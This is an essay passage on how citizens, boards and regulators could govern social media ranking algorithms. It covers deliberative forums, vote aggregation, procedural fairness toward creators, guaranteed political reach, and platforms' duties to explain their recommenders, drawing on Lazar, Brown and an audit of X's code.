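It is less clear what Meta did with the advice. In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), Meta promised to publish the results, respond to them and explain any action it took. Its overview page now names one product change, a tool called "mute assist" that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds, although the forum considered 56 proposals and dealt mainly with members-only spaces. After the climate assemblies, 9to5Mac relayed a journalist's complaint that Facebook wouldn't say what the groups had decided, although BIT did publish the outcome.

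The forums have since shrunk and moved to other subjects. Those on generative AI and AI agents had 1,545 participants in 2023, 887 in 2024 and 503 in 2025. Another covered AI glasses and similar devices (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). None of these forums was about how Facebook or Instagram ranks ordinary posts. The forums are consultative, because Meta chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. In 2022, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take their views seriously, but they had no way to make it do so. If Meta made a promise like the one in Ovadya's second step, the public could at least see when the company had broken it.

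### Turning people's judgements into rankings

An assembly can't discuss every post. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested one solution in *WeBuildAI* (2019), a project with a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and delivers it to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible deliveries, such as one to a nearby organisation and one to a poorer area further away. Software learned a model of each person's priorities from these choices. People could also write their own scoring rule and decide whether it or the learned model represented them better.

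For each donation, every model then ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined these votes. With three recipients, for example, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none. Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident in their models and that the method improved how the charity distributed food. But the trial was small, and most participants shared the charity's goals and had little reason to cheat.

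A platform could use similar models to set its default feed. These would represent what each user thinks the recommender should do, whereas the platform's existing models predict what she will click. The two kinds of model could score the same video differently.

Tournesol, a non-profit project, asks volunteers which of two YouTube videos people should see more often, and lets them compare the videos on qualities such as reliability. The project turns these comparisons into scores and recommends videos with high scores. In a simple version of the method, the odds that people prefer one video to another depend on the difference between the two scores. If three in four people prefer video A to B, and three in four prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 each time. The method then predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or 90%, even if nobody has compared those two videos.

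Tournesol also limits how much one person can change a score. Suppose four volunteers give a video 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a fifth gives it 100 to promote it. The fifth score raises the average from 3 to 22.4, but the median, or middle value, stays at 3. A limit of this kind protects against one dishonest person but not against a group that makes up most of the voters. It also doesn't make the volunteers representative. Many of Tournesol's early contributors came from the audience of a French-language science channel run by one of its founders, so its scores reflect what a public-spirited minority recommends.

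### Citizen boards with binding powers

Aytac would give citizens authority over the companies. Each of the largest platforms would have a national board of 51 people, chosen by lot and well paid. They would serve for three years, with a third of the members replaced every year. A board could freeze an algorithm, veto a new one or commission a replacement from a university, a research institute or the company's own engineers. No platform has such a board yet.

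The members would describe the effects they wanted, choose a team to write the code, and check the results. The company would have to cooperate. For example, a board might ask for a feed in which almost nobody gets more than three sad videos in a row, and leave the engineers to find a ranking rule that does this. The ten largest political parties would each appoint one expert to advise the board. Members could also make experts debate each other in public hearings, so that laypeople could see which claims held up.

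Parliament could in principle use the same powers, but Aytac worries that politicians would use them to stay in office. Lobbyists also find it harder to influence a lottery than an election, and board members can't seek another term. But a lottery doesn't remove the danger of capture, because the legislature would create the board, partly fund it and be able to abolish it. A government that abolished the board would have to do so openly.

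Critics of mini-publics reply that nobody elected the members and nobody can vote them out. Aytac answers that the boards would take their powers from companies, whose executives the public didn't elect either. The boards would also have to give public reasons for their decisions, and movements that collected enough signatures could send representatives to the hearings that set each board's agenda.

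A board of 51 is also small enough to misrepresent the public by chance. If 45% of citizens support a proposal, a random board of 51 will contain a majority in favour about 24% of the time, compared with about 1% for a panel of 500. Aytac concedes that 51 is too few for accurate representation but thinks that a larger board would struggle to govern. To address both problems, the board could draft proposals and a much larger panel could vote on the most important ones.

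Even a representative board might vote to hide an unpopular minority's posts. Aytac would let constitutional courts overturn decisions that discriminate or restrict free speech unacceptably, though the courts would have to settle how much reach a speaker is entitled to. The participants in Meta's forums were reluctant to punish people, but they were discussing climate posts and bullying, and might have been harsher about a religion that most of them disliked. It would be safer to let boards decide matters such as repetition, autoplay or the share of local news, but not vote on particular opinions.

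### When a vote has no stable winner

Voting works well when there is one number to set. Suppose the five members of a panel want the weight on replies to be 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10. If each member likes other weights less the further they are from their favourite in either direction, their preferences are single-peaked, and the median, 4, beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote. The members who want 1, 2 and 4 would vote for it over 6, and those who want 4, 6 and 10 would vote for it over 2. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this result holds generally for single-peaked preferences.

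Members also can't gain by exaggerating. If the member who wants 10 asks for 30, the average of the five requests rises from 4.6 to 8.6, but the median stays the same.

However, preferences over a weight may not be single-peaked, because most people care about its results rather than the number itself. If hostility is low at weights of 1 and 10 but high at 5, someone who dislikes hostility will prefer either of those weights to 5. The panel could avoid this by voting on a result, such as the share of views that local news should get, and leaving engineers to find the weight that produces it.

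Choosing among several aims is harder. A panel deciding whether its feed should mainly promote accuracy, enjoyment or calm might split evenly among the three.

| Share of the panel | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Accuracy | Enjoyment | Calm |
| One third | Enjoyment | Calm | Accuracy |
| One third | Calm | Accuracy | Enjoyment |

The panel prefers accuracy to enjoyment, enjoyment to calm, and calm to accuracy, each by two to one. Whichever aim it adopts, two thirds of its members would prefer a particular alternative. The result therefore depends on the order of the votes. If the panel first chooses between accuracy and enjoyment, accuracy wins and then loses to calm. Accuracy is the final winner if the first vote is between enjoyment and calm, because enjoyment wins that vote and then loses to accuracy. A company that set the order could get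 any of the three aims, even if the votes were honest.

A Borda count gives all three aims the same number of points, and pairwise scores like Tournesol's would also be equal. The panel might therefore give each aim a third of the feed. Suppose each member values a feed at twice the share given to their first choice plus the share given to their second. The equal split is then worth 1 to everyone. A feed with 30% accuracy, 50% enjoyment and 20% calm is worth 1.1 to the first group in the table, 1.2 to the second and only 0.7 to the third, so it beats the equal split by two to one. But that feed would lose to one with 50% accuracy, 20% enjoyment and 30% calm.

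Ovadya's 70% threshold would stop the cycle, because no aim can win more than 67%. But then no recommendation would bind the company, so it could keep its existing ranking.

How often this happens matters more than whether it can happen. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) studied panels that had deliberated on public questions and found that members' preferences tended to move closer to being single-peaked, especially on issues that had previously received little attention. People may still disagree about the best option after deliberating, but they more often agree on how the options line up along a single scale. That makes a stable winner more likely, which is a practical reason to hold discussions before a vote on feeds.

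### Stating the aim openly

A social choice function is a rule that turns everyone's preferences into one decision. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no such rule can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Boutilier and colleagues take this to mean that a recommender can't rely on a universal rule that nobody could dispute. They add that voting can still work, since the theorem shows only that any rule will do something unreasonable for some set of preferences.

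They still want designers to write down a social choice function, because doing so forces designers to say whose losses they will accept for whose gains. For example, suppose one ranking gives three users benefits of 9, 8 and 1, and another gives each of them 5. The first is better if the goal is to maximise the total (18 against 15), and the second is better if the goal is to protect the worst-off user. A designer could also maximise the total but reject any ranking that leaves someone more than 3 worse off than under the current feed. An engineer who just maximises clicks also makes such a choice, perhaps without noticing.

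Citizens can choose between these aims without knowing any mathematics, but they need to know roughly what each would mean for users, and the numbers must be comparable. Platforms usually estimate benefits from how often people return, so a user who can't stop scrolling might appear to benefit most. A panel that voted to maximise total benefit without asking how the platform measured it could endorse the feed it wanted to change.

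### Which public decides for a global platform

Facebook and TikTok operate in most of the world, so it isn't obvious whose votes should count. *Beyond Individual Accountability* starts from the principle that the people who use or are affected by an activity should control it. But those people are difficult to identify, and the group can change quickly. States are also unlikely to give foreigners a vote, and they are the main bodies that can enforce a decision. Bogiatzis-Gibbons therefore still gives states the central role.

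Limiting the vote to a platform's users would exclude people who don't use it but are affected by its influence on politics. Aytac argues that all citizens have a comparable interest in the quality of public debate, so he proposes drawing board members from the whole population, with users well represented.

If organisers drew a single panel of 6,300 people at random from the world's population, only about 14 would live in the Netherlands, and they would have almost no influence over how feeds treat Dutch elections. Platforms can rank posts differently in different countries, as Facebook has done, so national panels could decide most questions about what people in their own country see.

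Some effects would still cross borders. A ranking that suits most people in one country might spread hatred of a neighbouring people who have no vote there, or cut off a foreign creator's income. In *Platform Democracy Now!*, Gowder (2023) proposes several layers of councils that could both make rules and settle disputes. For instance, an international council might set minimum protections and let each country decide how much local news to include.

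National panels would be little use where the government punishes dissent, because members couldn't safely say what they thought. The Belfer Center suggests a global assembly might make it harder for such a government to claim that its own rules serve its people, but concedes the effect could be small.

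## What a fair procedure for ranking would require

No company, minister or citizens' panel that chooses a feed's aim can promise how users and creators will respond to it. One answer is to judge a recommender by its procedure. Courts are already judged partly this way, since they owe a defendant a known law, an impartial judge and a chance to answer the charge, but not an acquittal. Procedural fairness in ranking likewise concerns how a platform makes and applies its decisions, not how much exposure each person gets.

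### Ranking as a form of governing

In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar argues that platforms owe people a fair procedure because platforms govern. He defines governing as making, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. Platforms decide whether people can write anonymously, whether strangers can reply to them and which posts reach an audience, and these decisions give some users power over others.

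Platforms can also govern in ways a state usually can't. A city forbids harassment and punishes people who commit it anyway. MacInnes, in *Algorithms and the justification of power*, gives the example of Facebook's virtual world Horizon Worlds, where the software stops one person's avatar from coming too close to another's, so nobody can break the rule. Ranking is less absolute, but the man who wrote the bus-lane complaint can't disobey the ranking rule either. He can post the complaint, but the software determines whether his neighbour comes across it.

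Lazar compares a platform to an authority that designs the only language strangers have in common, watches how they use it and can revise it overnight. Telling this authority not to interfere would be useless, because every version of the language makes some things easier to say than others. Principles of free expression limit when the authority may silence people, but they don't settle what the language should be good for. Lazar uses "communicative justice" for the missing principles, which concern how to promote people's interests in communicating while treating them as equals.

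Lazar argues, as MacInnes reports, that a platform can't justify its rules by saying its users agreed to them, because staying away is no longer a reasonable option for most people, and those who do stay away still live with the platform's effects on society. The second reason is stronger, since plenty of people manage without TikTok but can't opt out of an election in which its users vote. Lazar also argues that competition wouldn't be enough, because a rival's better behavior doesn't make a company's bad conduct acceptable.

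### Purpose, procedure and authority

If platforms govern, they must use their power for a good purpose, through a fair procedure and with the authority to do so. A company that secretly promoted accurate reports about a flood would have a good purpose but a bad procedure. A parliament that openly ordered every feed to maximise viewing time would have authority and perhaps a fair procedure, but a poor purpose. To show why authority matters separately, Lazar imagines an AI system that runs all public communication well and fairly. People could still ask who gave it the right to decide what counts as running it well. In a later version of the Knight Institute essay, he judges that today's platforms fall short of all three requirements.

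Lazar's account of purpose starts from what people get out of communicating. They want others to acknowledge them, take them seriously and talk with them as equals. Communication also helps them learn, make plans together, find people like themselves and have fun. Lazar adds a collective interest, "civic robustness", which is the public's ability to notice how powerful people and organisations act and to organise a response. One person can't have this alone because it depends on whether others are well informed and trust each other enough to act together.

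People disagree about what is worth seeing, so Lazar picks interests that someone would have whatever their politics. He sees an advantage in chronological feeds, which make no judgement about what a post contains, but he doesn't think they avoid the problem, because they leave each user to do the filtering and give up the chance to draw many people's attention to the same abuse of power. Even with an agreed list of interests, people will dispute whether a particular post informs or manipulates. Somebody has to settle those disputes, and Lazar wants democratic governments to set a broad mandate while staying well away from day-to-day ranking. He worries that schemes run by the platforms themselves would become "participation theater", in which the company still controls the agenda. Meta's forums on bullying and climate posts suggest that this worry is justified.

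A fair procedure limits whoever controls the ranking. Before a platform applies its ranking rules, it should publish them and let people comment. While applying them, it should be open and consistent. Afterwards, others should be able to audit what it did, contest it and hold someone responsible.

The philosopher Renée Jørgensen thinks this is the wrong starting point. In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, Jørgensen (2023) starts with the people under the rules and asks which options they need if nobody is to dominate them. From this perspective, platforms look less novel, because laws also govern by leaving some options unavailable. American women couldn't get credit in their own names until 1974. The system didn't make them eligible, so there was no ban for them to break. A park bench with armrests in the middle keeps people from sleeping on it without a sign forbidding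 it. A platform can likewise limit a group's exposure without banning its posts, by never including them among the candidates for strangers' feeds.

Jørgensen therefore thinks that cities are no more neutral than feeds, and that ideas about one can help with the other. The philosopher Quill Kukla argues that residents' right to their city includes changing it as well as using it. Jørgensen extends this to a right to "the algorithmic city", which would give people appropriate influence over the rules that govern them online. Under this right, a company that applied its ranking rule with perfect consistency could still wrong its users if they had no say in what the rule was.

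### Requirements that someone can check

"Be fair" is too vague for an auditor to check, but much of fairness can be broken down into specific requirements that people outside the ranking team could test.

| Requirement | A possible check |
|---|---|
| Rules fixed in advance | Compare the dated, published rule with the software that ran that day |
| Like cases treated alike | Post the same clip from matched accounts many times and compare its average reach |
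| No secret favours | Search the software for boosts to named accounts or posts and ask for the published reason |
| Notice and reasons for demotion | Sample demoted posts and see whether their authors received a message naming the rule |
| Appeal | Have someone new decide a random sample of rejected appeals again |
| Independent review | Confirm that reviewers can get the data and publish without the company's consent |

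A platform can fix its ranking rules in advance and still use the method of repeated correction, which needs weights that can change daily. To do both, it would publish the target, the limits within which software may adjust the weights, and the name of whoever can change the target or those limits. People would then know the rules in advance, though not the future weights. The platform would also keep a dated record of every weight.

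Secret favours are easier to define. Twitter's engineers granted one when they applied a multiplier of 1,000 to Elon Musk's posts. Griffin's *The Law and Political Economy of Online Visibility* describes another at TikTok, which built a tool that let staff pick individual videos to "go viral", for example to promote songs from major record labels. TikTok has also announced that influencers who make videos for advertisers' campaigns can earn extra views. That favour is public, so it passes the test, although creators without a sponsor might not think it fair.

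The requirement that like cases be treated alike is the hardest to define, because a personalised feed is supposed to rank the same chess video differently for different viewers. The requirement can still apply to the reasons for a ranking. If a viewer is predicted to react the same way to two posts, their authors' religions shouldn't decide which comes first. But the predictions may reflect viewers' prejudices, and checking the ranking formula won't reveal that.

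The EU's Digital Services Act already requires much of what the table lists. Besides disclosing their main ranking criteria, platforms must state their content policies clearly (Article 14), give reasons when they remove, demote or otherwise restrict a post (Article 17), and offer ways to appeal (Articles 20 and 21). Independent auditors must check the very large platforms every year (Article 37).

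However, it doesn't cover every loss of reach. Suppose two authors each lose half their audience, one because a filter classed a post as borderline and demoted it, the other because the company halved the weight on replies. On the reading that Griffin adopts from Leerssen, only the first can demand reasons and appeal, because the platform acted against a particular post under its policies rather than changing a general criterion. Authors also rarely know that a platform has demoted them, so they may not notice when it fails to tell them.

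Extending individual appeals to all ranking decisions would be impractical, because a system that picks 35 posts from 1,000 candidates passes over 965 each time someone opens the app. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Lazar proposes keeping individual appeals mainly for bans and suspensions, which can cut people off from an audience they have built in good faith. For ranking, he wants reviewers to examine the whole system and the affected community to be able to contest its overall effects.

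Some bias in ranking can be detected only by comparing groups, which is one reason to prefer reviewing the whole system over hearing appeals about single videos. Suppose a recommender gives gay creators' videos 5% less reach than similar videos by others. No creator could detect this from their own figures, because views vary far more than that from one video to the next, but a comparison of a million videos could reveal it. A successful appeal about one video would leave the bias in place for the rest.

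Griffin's deeper criticism is that creators can challenge departures from the criteria, but not the criteria themselves. A platform chooses what to reward largely to earn advertising revenue, and the law then protects everyone's chance to compete for that reward. People with money, time and equipment will tend to win, and a fair procedure makes their success look deserved. Griffin calls this ideal "market justice" and prefers structural reforms that give people a collective say in how platforms select content. This economic argument leads Griffin close to Jørgensen's right to influence the rules.

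The engineers who would have to carry out these requirements have no settled definition of fairness. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2022 interviews with 11 people who build recommenders at seven large technology companies. The interviewees struggled to say what fairness meant, partly because users' and creators' interests conflict, and they had little time to work on the question. Researchers also disagree, with some calling a process fair if it avoids certain inputs and others only if the people affected help design it.

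### Fair in advance, unfair afterwards

A rule can be fair in what each creator can expect beforehand and still produce unfair results through luck. *Individual Fairness for Social Media Influencers* (Ionescu, Pagan and Hannák, 2023) shows how much the two can differ. In its model, creators differ in quality and all users agree on who is better. In each round, the platform recommends one creator to each user, who follows that creator only if the creator is better than everyone the user already follows.

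Suppose there are three creators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, in descending order of quality, and the platform recommends only whoever has the most followers. All three start with no followers, so in the first round the platform picks one at random for each user, and each creator gets about a third of the users. With many users an exact tie is very unlikely, so one creator has a slight lead, and in the second round the platform recommends that creator to everybody.

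If Ana leads, all users follow her. If Ben leads, he gains Cleo's followers, but Ana's ignore him. If Cleo leads, nobody new follows her, because everyone else already follows someone better. After that nothing changes, since the platform recommends only the leader.

| Leader after the first round | Users who follow Ana | Users who follow Ben | Users who follow Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 33% | 33% |
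| Ben | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| Cleo | 33% | 33% | 33%, just ahead |
| Average of the three cases | 56% | 44% | 33% |

The averages fall in order of quality, which is what Ionescu and colleagues mean by fairness in advance. Fairness in this sense doesn't mean that the creators have equal prospects, although they are equally likely to take the early lead. Ana, the best of them, still finishes first only a third of the time. All three finish in the right order only if Ana leads after the first round and Ben is ahead of Cleo, which happens one time in six. With ten creators, the chance of the right order is one in 3.6 million.

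This platform could pass nearly every check in the earlier table. Its rule is simple and public, applies to everyone and gives no one special treatment. If Ana appealed, a reviewer would correctly tell her that the platform had followed the rule, but she needs a different rule. Her case illustrates Griffin's point.

One alternative is to keep recommending creators at random. Everyone eventually comes across Ana and follows her. About half the users meet Ben before Ana and follow him too, and about a third meet Cleo before either of the others and follow her. With three creators and many users, the follower counts almost always put the creators in the right order. With 100 creators and 10,000 users, the 50th-best creator can expect 200 followers and the 51st about 196, so chance will often reverse them. Ionescu and colleagues find that random recommendation guarantees a fair final place only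 to the best creator and the worst. They count a place as fair if it is no lower than the creator's quality deserves, so the worst creator's place is always fair because nobody can finish below last.

Random recommendation is also slow. The popularity rule settles within about two rounds, while a user choosing blindly among 100 creators takes 100 rounds on average to find the best one. A creator who needs an income this year may have quit by then. And real users don't agree on a single order of quality, so it would often be unclear which final order was fair.

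### What fairness to creators costs users

Giving creators a fairer share of exposure may mean showing users things they like less. Lazar sees no general reason to put speakers before audiences or the reverse, so it matters how much users lose. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, find that this loss depends largely on how much users' tastes differ.

A user's score is how well she does as a share of how well she would do if the platform always showed her favourite item. An item's score is its success as a share of what it would get if the platform showed it to everyone. The platform first tries to raise the lowest item score, then raises the lowest user score as far as the first goal allows.

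Suppose a platform has two videos, one about chess and one about football, and each user values one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. If half the users prefer chess and half prefer football, the platform can show everyone their favourite, which gives users the most value possible and the videos equal exposure. If everyone prefers football, showing the chess video to anyone makes that user worse off. To give the videos equal exposure, the platform must show each half the time, which lowers the average value to a user from 0.9 to 0.5, a loss of 44%.

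Greenwood and colleagues proved that, for two groups with opposite tastes, readers lose least from a fairness rule when the groups are equal in size. They then built a prototype that recommends new computer science papers to researchers. Without any fairness rule, more than 47% of papers had almost no chance of reaching anyone. The prototype could give the worst-off paper about 90% of its best possible result with fairly little loss to the worst-off reader. Beyond that point that loss rose steeply, and it was greater among readers with similar interests. A regulator would therefore do better to require a fair share across a whole platform than within each narrow community, where tastes are most alike.

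New users could fare worse under a fairness rule. A platform that knows nothing about someone may assume she has average tastes, so she appears to have no strong preferences. The rule then gives the platform a reason to send her the items nobody else wants. In theory, she could lose all the value of the recommendations. In the prototype, the rule didn't increase the average harm to unfamiliar readers, but only because their recommendations were already poor.

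### A guaranteed minimum reach for political posts

Étienne Brown would give political speakers a guaranteed share of exposure. He argues that two citizens with one vote each aren't political equals if only one can pay for campaigns and lobbyists. He follows the philosopher Niko Kolodny in holding that such informal inequalities of influence matter as much as unequal votes would. Reach is a source of informal influence, and platforms distribute it very unevenly. In the study of Twitter that Brown cites, the top 1% of users got far more attention than the other 99% combined.

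Some of that gap reflects what people want to hear. Brown thinks that two people who are equally keen to speak and equally able to interest an audience should ideally have the same chance of reaching one. But a platform can't tell whether a post failed because it was dull or because its author had no money, free time or existing followers. Brown proposes giving authors the benefit of the doubt, since he thinks it is worse to wrongly ignore a citizen than to wrongly promote a dull post.

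The result is a "recommendation floor". In Brown's illustration, the typical user's political posts get fewer than 500 impressions (appearances in someone's feed) a week in total. The platform would guarantee each verified account 500 impressions for each of up to ten political posts a week, or up to 5,000 impressions. It would show the posts to people likely to care about them, so a post in Japanese about Tokyo bike lanes would go to Tokyo residents interested in cycling or traffic. Posts that break the platform's rules wouldn't qualify. Verification would stop one person from claiming the guarantee through several accounts, though it could also exclude people who can't safely reveal who they are.

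Brown considers two other remedies. A ceiling on reach would do more to reduce inequality, but it could also stop a video of police brutality from spreading. Extra reach for disadvantaged groups would require platforms to collect sensitive information and would tempt people to lie about themselves.

Brown answers three objections to floors. Some libertarians say that owners may exclude whomever they like, as a shopping mall may keep out campaigners. Brown replies that an owner's rights depend on how the space is used. A café owner may not choose customers by race, even though people may choose their dinner guests that way, and large platforms now serve as places for public debate. Offering a speaker another website is like offering her a deserted park instead of the main square. This is a good argument for letting people in, but a floor also requires platforms to find speakers an audience,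 and a café that must serve every customer has no such duty. To justify a floor, Brown also needs Lazar's claim that platforms already distribute attention and so have to do it fairly.

Another objection is that floors force people to see posts they don't want. Brown answers that they can scroll past or block the author, and that they hardly choose what current feeds show them either. How well this answer holds up depends on how much of the feed the guaranteed posts fill. Suppose each user sees 100 posts a day, or 700 a week, and 1% of users claim the full 5,000 impressions that week for posts that would otherwise reach almost nobody. Guaranteed posts then take up 50 of every user's 700 posts, or 7%. If 10% of users claim the floor, the share is 71%, and at 14% guaranteed posts fill the entire feed. On an app where people see 400 posts a day, claims by 10% of users would take up 18%. These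 shares would rise if the floor encourages more people to take part, as Brown hopes, or if creators learn to make ordinary posts look political. A floor of 500 impressions would keep the share at 7% on the smaller feed even if 10% of users claimed it.

The remaining objection is that influencers and platforms might lose income. Brown replies that democratic aims can justify such losses, just as public health justifies warnings on cigarettes. That seems right for modest losses. But if a floor made the feed so dull that people left, the guaranteed posts would lose their audience too.

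Greenwood and colleagues' results suggest that Brown is right to match posts with interests. Showing the Tokyo cyclist's post sacrifices little if some users want it and others want something else. A floor would also help with the problem in the influencer model. If the popularity rule had to show every creator to a few new users in each round, Ana would eventually overtake Ben or Cleo, whatever happened in the first round. But according to research cited by Yan and colleagues, recommenders adjusted for fairness could expose creators to harassment by showing their work outside its intended audience. Someone may be interested in a religious minority because he hates it, so creators should be able to decline the floor.

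A floor is an outcome in one sense, because it guarantees exposure. Unlike most outcomes, it needs no one's cooperation beyond the platform's, as long as the feed has room for all the guaranteed impressions. The company can put a post on 500 screens, but can't make anyone read it, agree with it or vote differently. Brown's underlying aim is an equal opportunity to influence politics, and the 500 impressions are a rough means to it. The floor works a little like free airtime for candidates before an election, which treats them alike and leaves the result to voters.

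### When a fair procedure does harm

Suppose a platform publishes its ranking rule, applies it to everyone, explains each demotion and hears appeals promptly. A lonely teenager watches a few sad videos, and the platform, following its rule, recommends 60 more. The procedure was fair to her and to the creators, but she is still worse off.

Whether this counts against the procedure depends on what the procedure is for. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls contrasted a fair bet with a criminal trial. If people gamble fairly, whatever distribution results is fair, because there is no other standard for who ought to win. A trial has such a standard, which is to convict only the guilty, so an innocent person in prison has suffered an injustice even if the court made no mistake. Choosing between two equally good cat videos is like the bet, while deciding how many videos about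 self-loathing to show a 14-year-old is more like the trial.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar explains why looking at each decision separately can miss the harm. He imagines a man trapped in a tank and a thousand people with a button each. In one version, each button has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flooding the tank, but if everyone presses, the man has a 63% chance of drowning. In another, each button adds a litre of water and the man drowns once the tank holds more than 700 litres, so no single litre is enough to kill him.

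Some harms come from many posts together. One sad video or one sarcastic reply does little, and its author may deserve no penalty. Because the platform brings the posts together, Lazar would have it show them less without punishing their authors. Those authors would have no strong claim to a hearing, although he thinks that telling them the reason might lead some to post differently.

Lazar can accept the objection, because he never held that procedure was enough and thinks the purpose of power may matter most. The objection is a bigger problem for the conclusion that the law can specify only the ranking rule and the procedure. Adding a duty to look for harm, with independent reviewers and a deadline for responding, would not solve it, because a reviewer who finds that some teenagers get 60 sad videos in every hundred still has to know whether 60 is too many. The procedure can settle who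 decides that and how people may challenge the decision, but the decision itself sets a limit on exposure, which is an outcome. Such a limit is also among the easiest outcomes for a platform to achieve.

No such ceiling exists for hostility between parties, so a fair procedure matters more there. It won't end the hostility, but people who dislike what the feed is doing to their country could at least get the rule reviewed and argue for another one.

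## What can be explained about a recommender, and to whom

Before people can get a ranking rule reviewed, they have to know roughly what it is and who chose it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar argues that platforms owe this knowledge to the whole political community, and not only to someone whose post they have demoted. The argument has four premises:

1. Platforms use recommenders to govern people.
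2. Those who govern must follow a fair procedure (Lazar's "legitimacy") and have the authority to govern, except perhaps when something extremely valuable is at stake.
3. They meet these standards only if the people they govern can find out whether they do.
4. People can't find this out unless the platform can explain how it makes its decisions and who makes them.

Platforms therefore owe the community explanations. The third premise of this argument is the publicity requirement. One practical reason to accept it is that nobody can hold a company to a rule without being able to tell when the company breaks it. Another is an analogy between authority and consent, which counts for little if the person doesn't know what she is agreeing to. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter wardens at random, in secret, and keeps no record. When a warden tells a passer-by to pick up a wrapper, the passer-by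 can't distinguish the warden from any other stranger giving orders, so the town has failed to give its wardens authority.

Lazar also holds that people don't have equal relations with others if they can't tell whether those others treat them as equals. This is easier to dispute, because a firm that keeps salaries secret might pay a woman exactly what it pays her male colleagues. But she would still have good reason to ask for the figures, and the argument works without the stronger claim.

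A platform's explanation has to be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether the platform governs properly. The platform doesn't have to explain every ranking, as long as it could if asked. In a feed, where single decisions matter little but together matter a lot, Lazar thinks explaining the system is more urgent than explaining each decision. The person affected by a decision may also be the wrong person to rely on to question it. If a platform demotes a scam under a rule that nobody authorised, the scammer has little to complain about, but everyone else still has a reason to ask who made the rule.

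The platform also does not have to explain the inner workings of its model. A court explains a verdict by its evidence and procedure, without describing the judge's brain. A platform could likewise say which rule it applied, what data the model learned from, who made the important choices, and whether changing an irrelevant fact, such as the author's race, would change the result. Such an explanation can be enough to expose a serious fault. Australia's "Robodebt" system sent people thousands of demands to repay welfare benefits, and a court case revealed that it had used a rule it should not have applied, averaging people's incomes.

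### Whether good results or auditors would be enough

Lazar argues that good results don't remove the need to explain how a feed achieves them, because judging it by results alone would also excuse a wise dictator. The opposing view draws on medicine. Most patients would choose an unexplained treatment that works over a weaker one that doctors can explain, so an explanation might seem unnecessary if experiments showed that a feed left people better informed and less hostile. But trials can verify a treatment, and patients usually have reason to trust doctors, whose interests match their own. Many computer systems lack these advantages.

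Recommenders are closer to medicine in one way, because platforms test them in thousands of experiments a year. But a trial needs an agreed measure of success, and people disagree about what makes a feed good. A company that sells advertising can also profit from hours its users regret. Good results therefore satisfy only people who accept the company's idea of "good", which they can't do without knowing what it is.

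Few citizens will ever read code, so they could instead leave the checking to auditors. Lazar partly agrees. Armed forces don't explain their use of AI to the enemy, but they should explain it in a secure setting to the representatives who oversee them. Citizens then need reasons to trust the overseers. They can at least vote out a representative, but they have less reason to trust the auditors who check very large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, because the platforms pay those auditors.

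### Aim, rule, recommendation and effects

"Explain the algorithm" can mean at least four things. In the invented example from the first section, a stranger's complaint about a bus lane moved from last to first in a neighbour's feed when the company raised the weight on replies from 4 to 8.

| What the platform explains | Example | Who can use it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | "We want to start conversations" | Voters, to judge whether it is a good aim | Whether the rule serves it |
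| The rule and its weights | "A reply counts eight times as much as a like" | Creators, researchers and regulators | How the model predicts replies, and how people react to the rule |
| One recommendation | "You often reply to posts about parking" | The user, to correct her feed | Why the platform rewards replies, and what other people see |
| The effects | "This weight shows people 10% more quarrels" | Regulators, researchers and voters | What the company intended, and who chose the weight |

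In 2018, Facebook announced a change to its feed meant to promote "meaningful social interactions." Voters who approved of that aim could not check the ranking rule until three years later, when leaked documents made its points system public.

Platforms usually describe the rule in words. The EU requires them to disclose their "main parameters", and some did so before they had to. TikTok wrote in 2020 that finishing a longer video counts for more than living in the same country as its creator. A statement like this helps a user train her feed, but a regulator learns little from it about how strongly each signal affects the ranking. For example, the statement "replies count for more than likes" was true of the neighbour's feed both when the complaint came last and when it came first.

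An explanation of a single recommendation can be true and still mislead. Facebook introduced a "Why am I seeing this post?" button in 2019. If the neighbour pressed a similar button, she might learn that she often replies to posts about parking. That explanation is correct, because the complaint would have scored −0.06 and come last if her chance of replying had been 2% instead of 10%. But it would also have come last if the company had left the weight at 4. The company can explain the result by her habits and leave out its own decision.

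Voters probably care most about a recommender's effects, which nobody can learn just by reading its rule. Within a week of X's largest code release, Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reported on research into what X's feed favours. Outsiders need data for such research, and the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks. According to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, the Act neither mentions nor excludes source code. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

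### What X has published

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommender's code. When it first did so in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, Musk said outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would probably show people. Messing, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, saw no sign that the published parts were fake, but called the release highly redacted and incomplete. An accompanying file gave weights that counted a reply 27 times as much as a like, but Twitter did not include the trained model and the data needed to apply them.

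Bekavac and Mayer examined the version of the recommender code that X released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until it ended or depended on something X hadn't published. They then graded each component by how much a reader could learn about it.

| What a reader can learn | Example |
|---|---|
| Everything | The main ranking system drops posts more than 48 hours old |
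| What a step does, but not how strongly | The system multiplies 30 weights by predictions, but the published weights are all zero |
| That a step happens, and what it produces | X's AI model, Grok, labels posts as spam or low quality |
| Only a name | An internal table lists "evergreen" posts |

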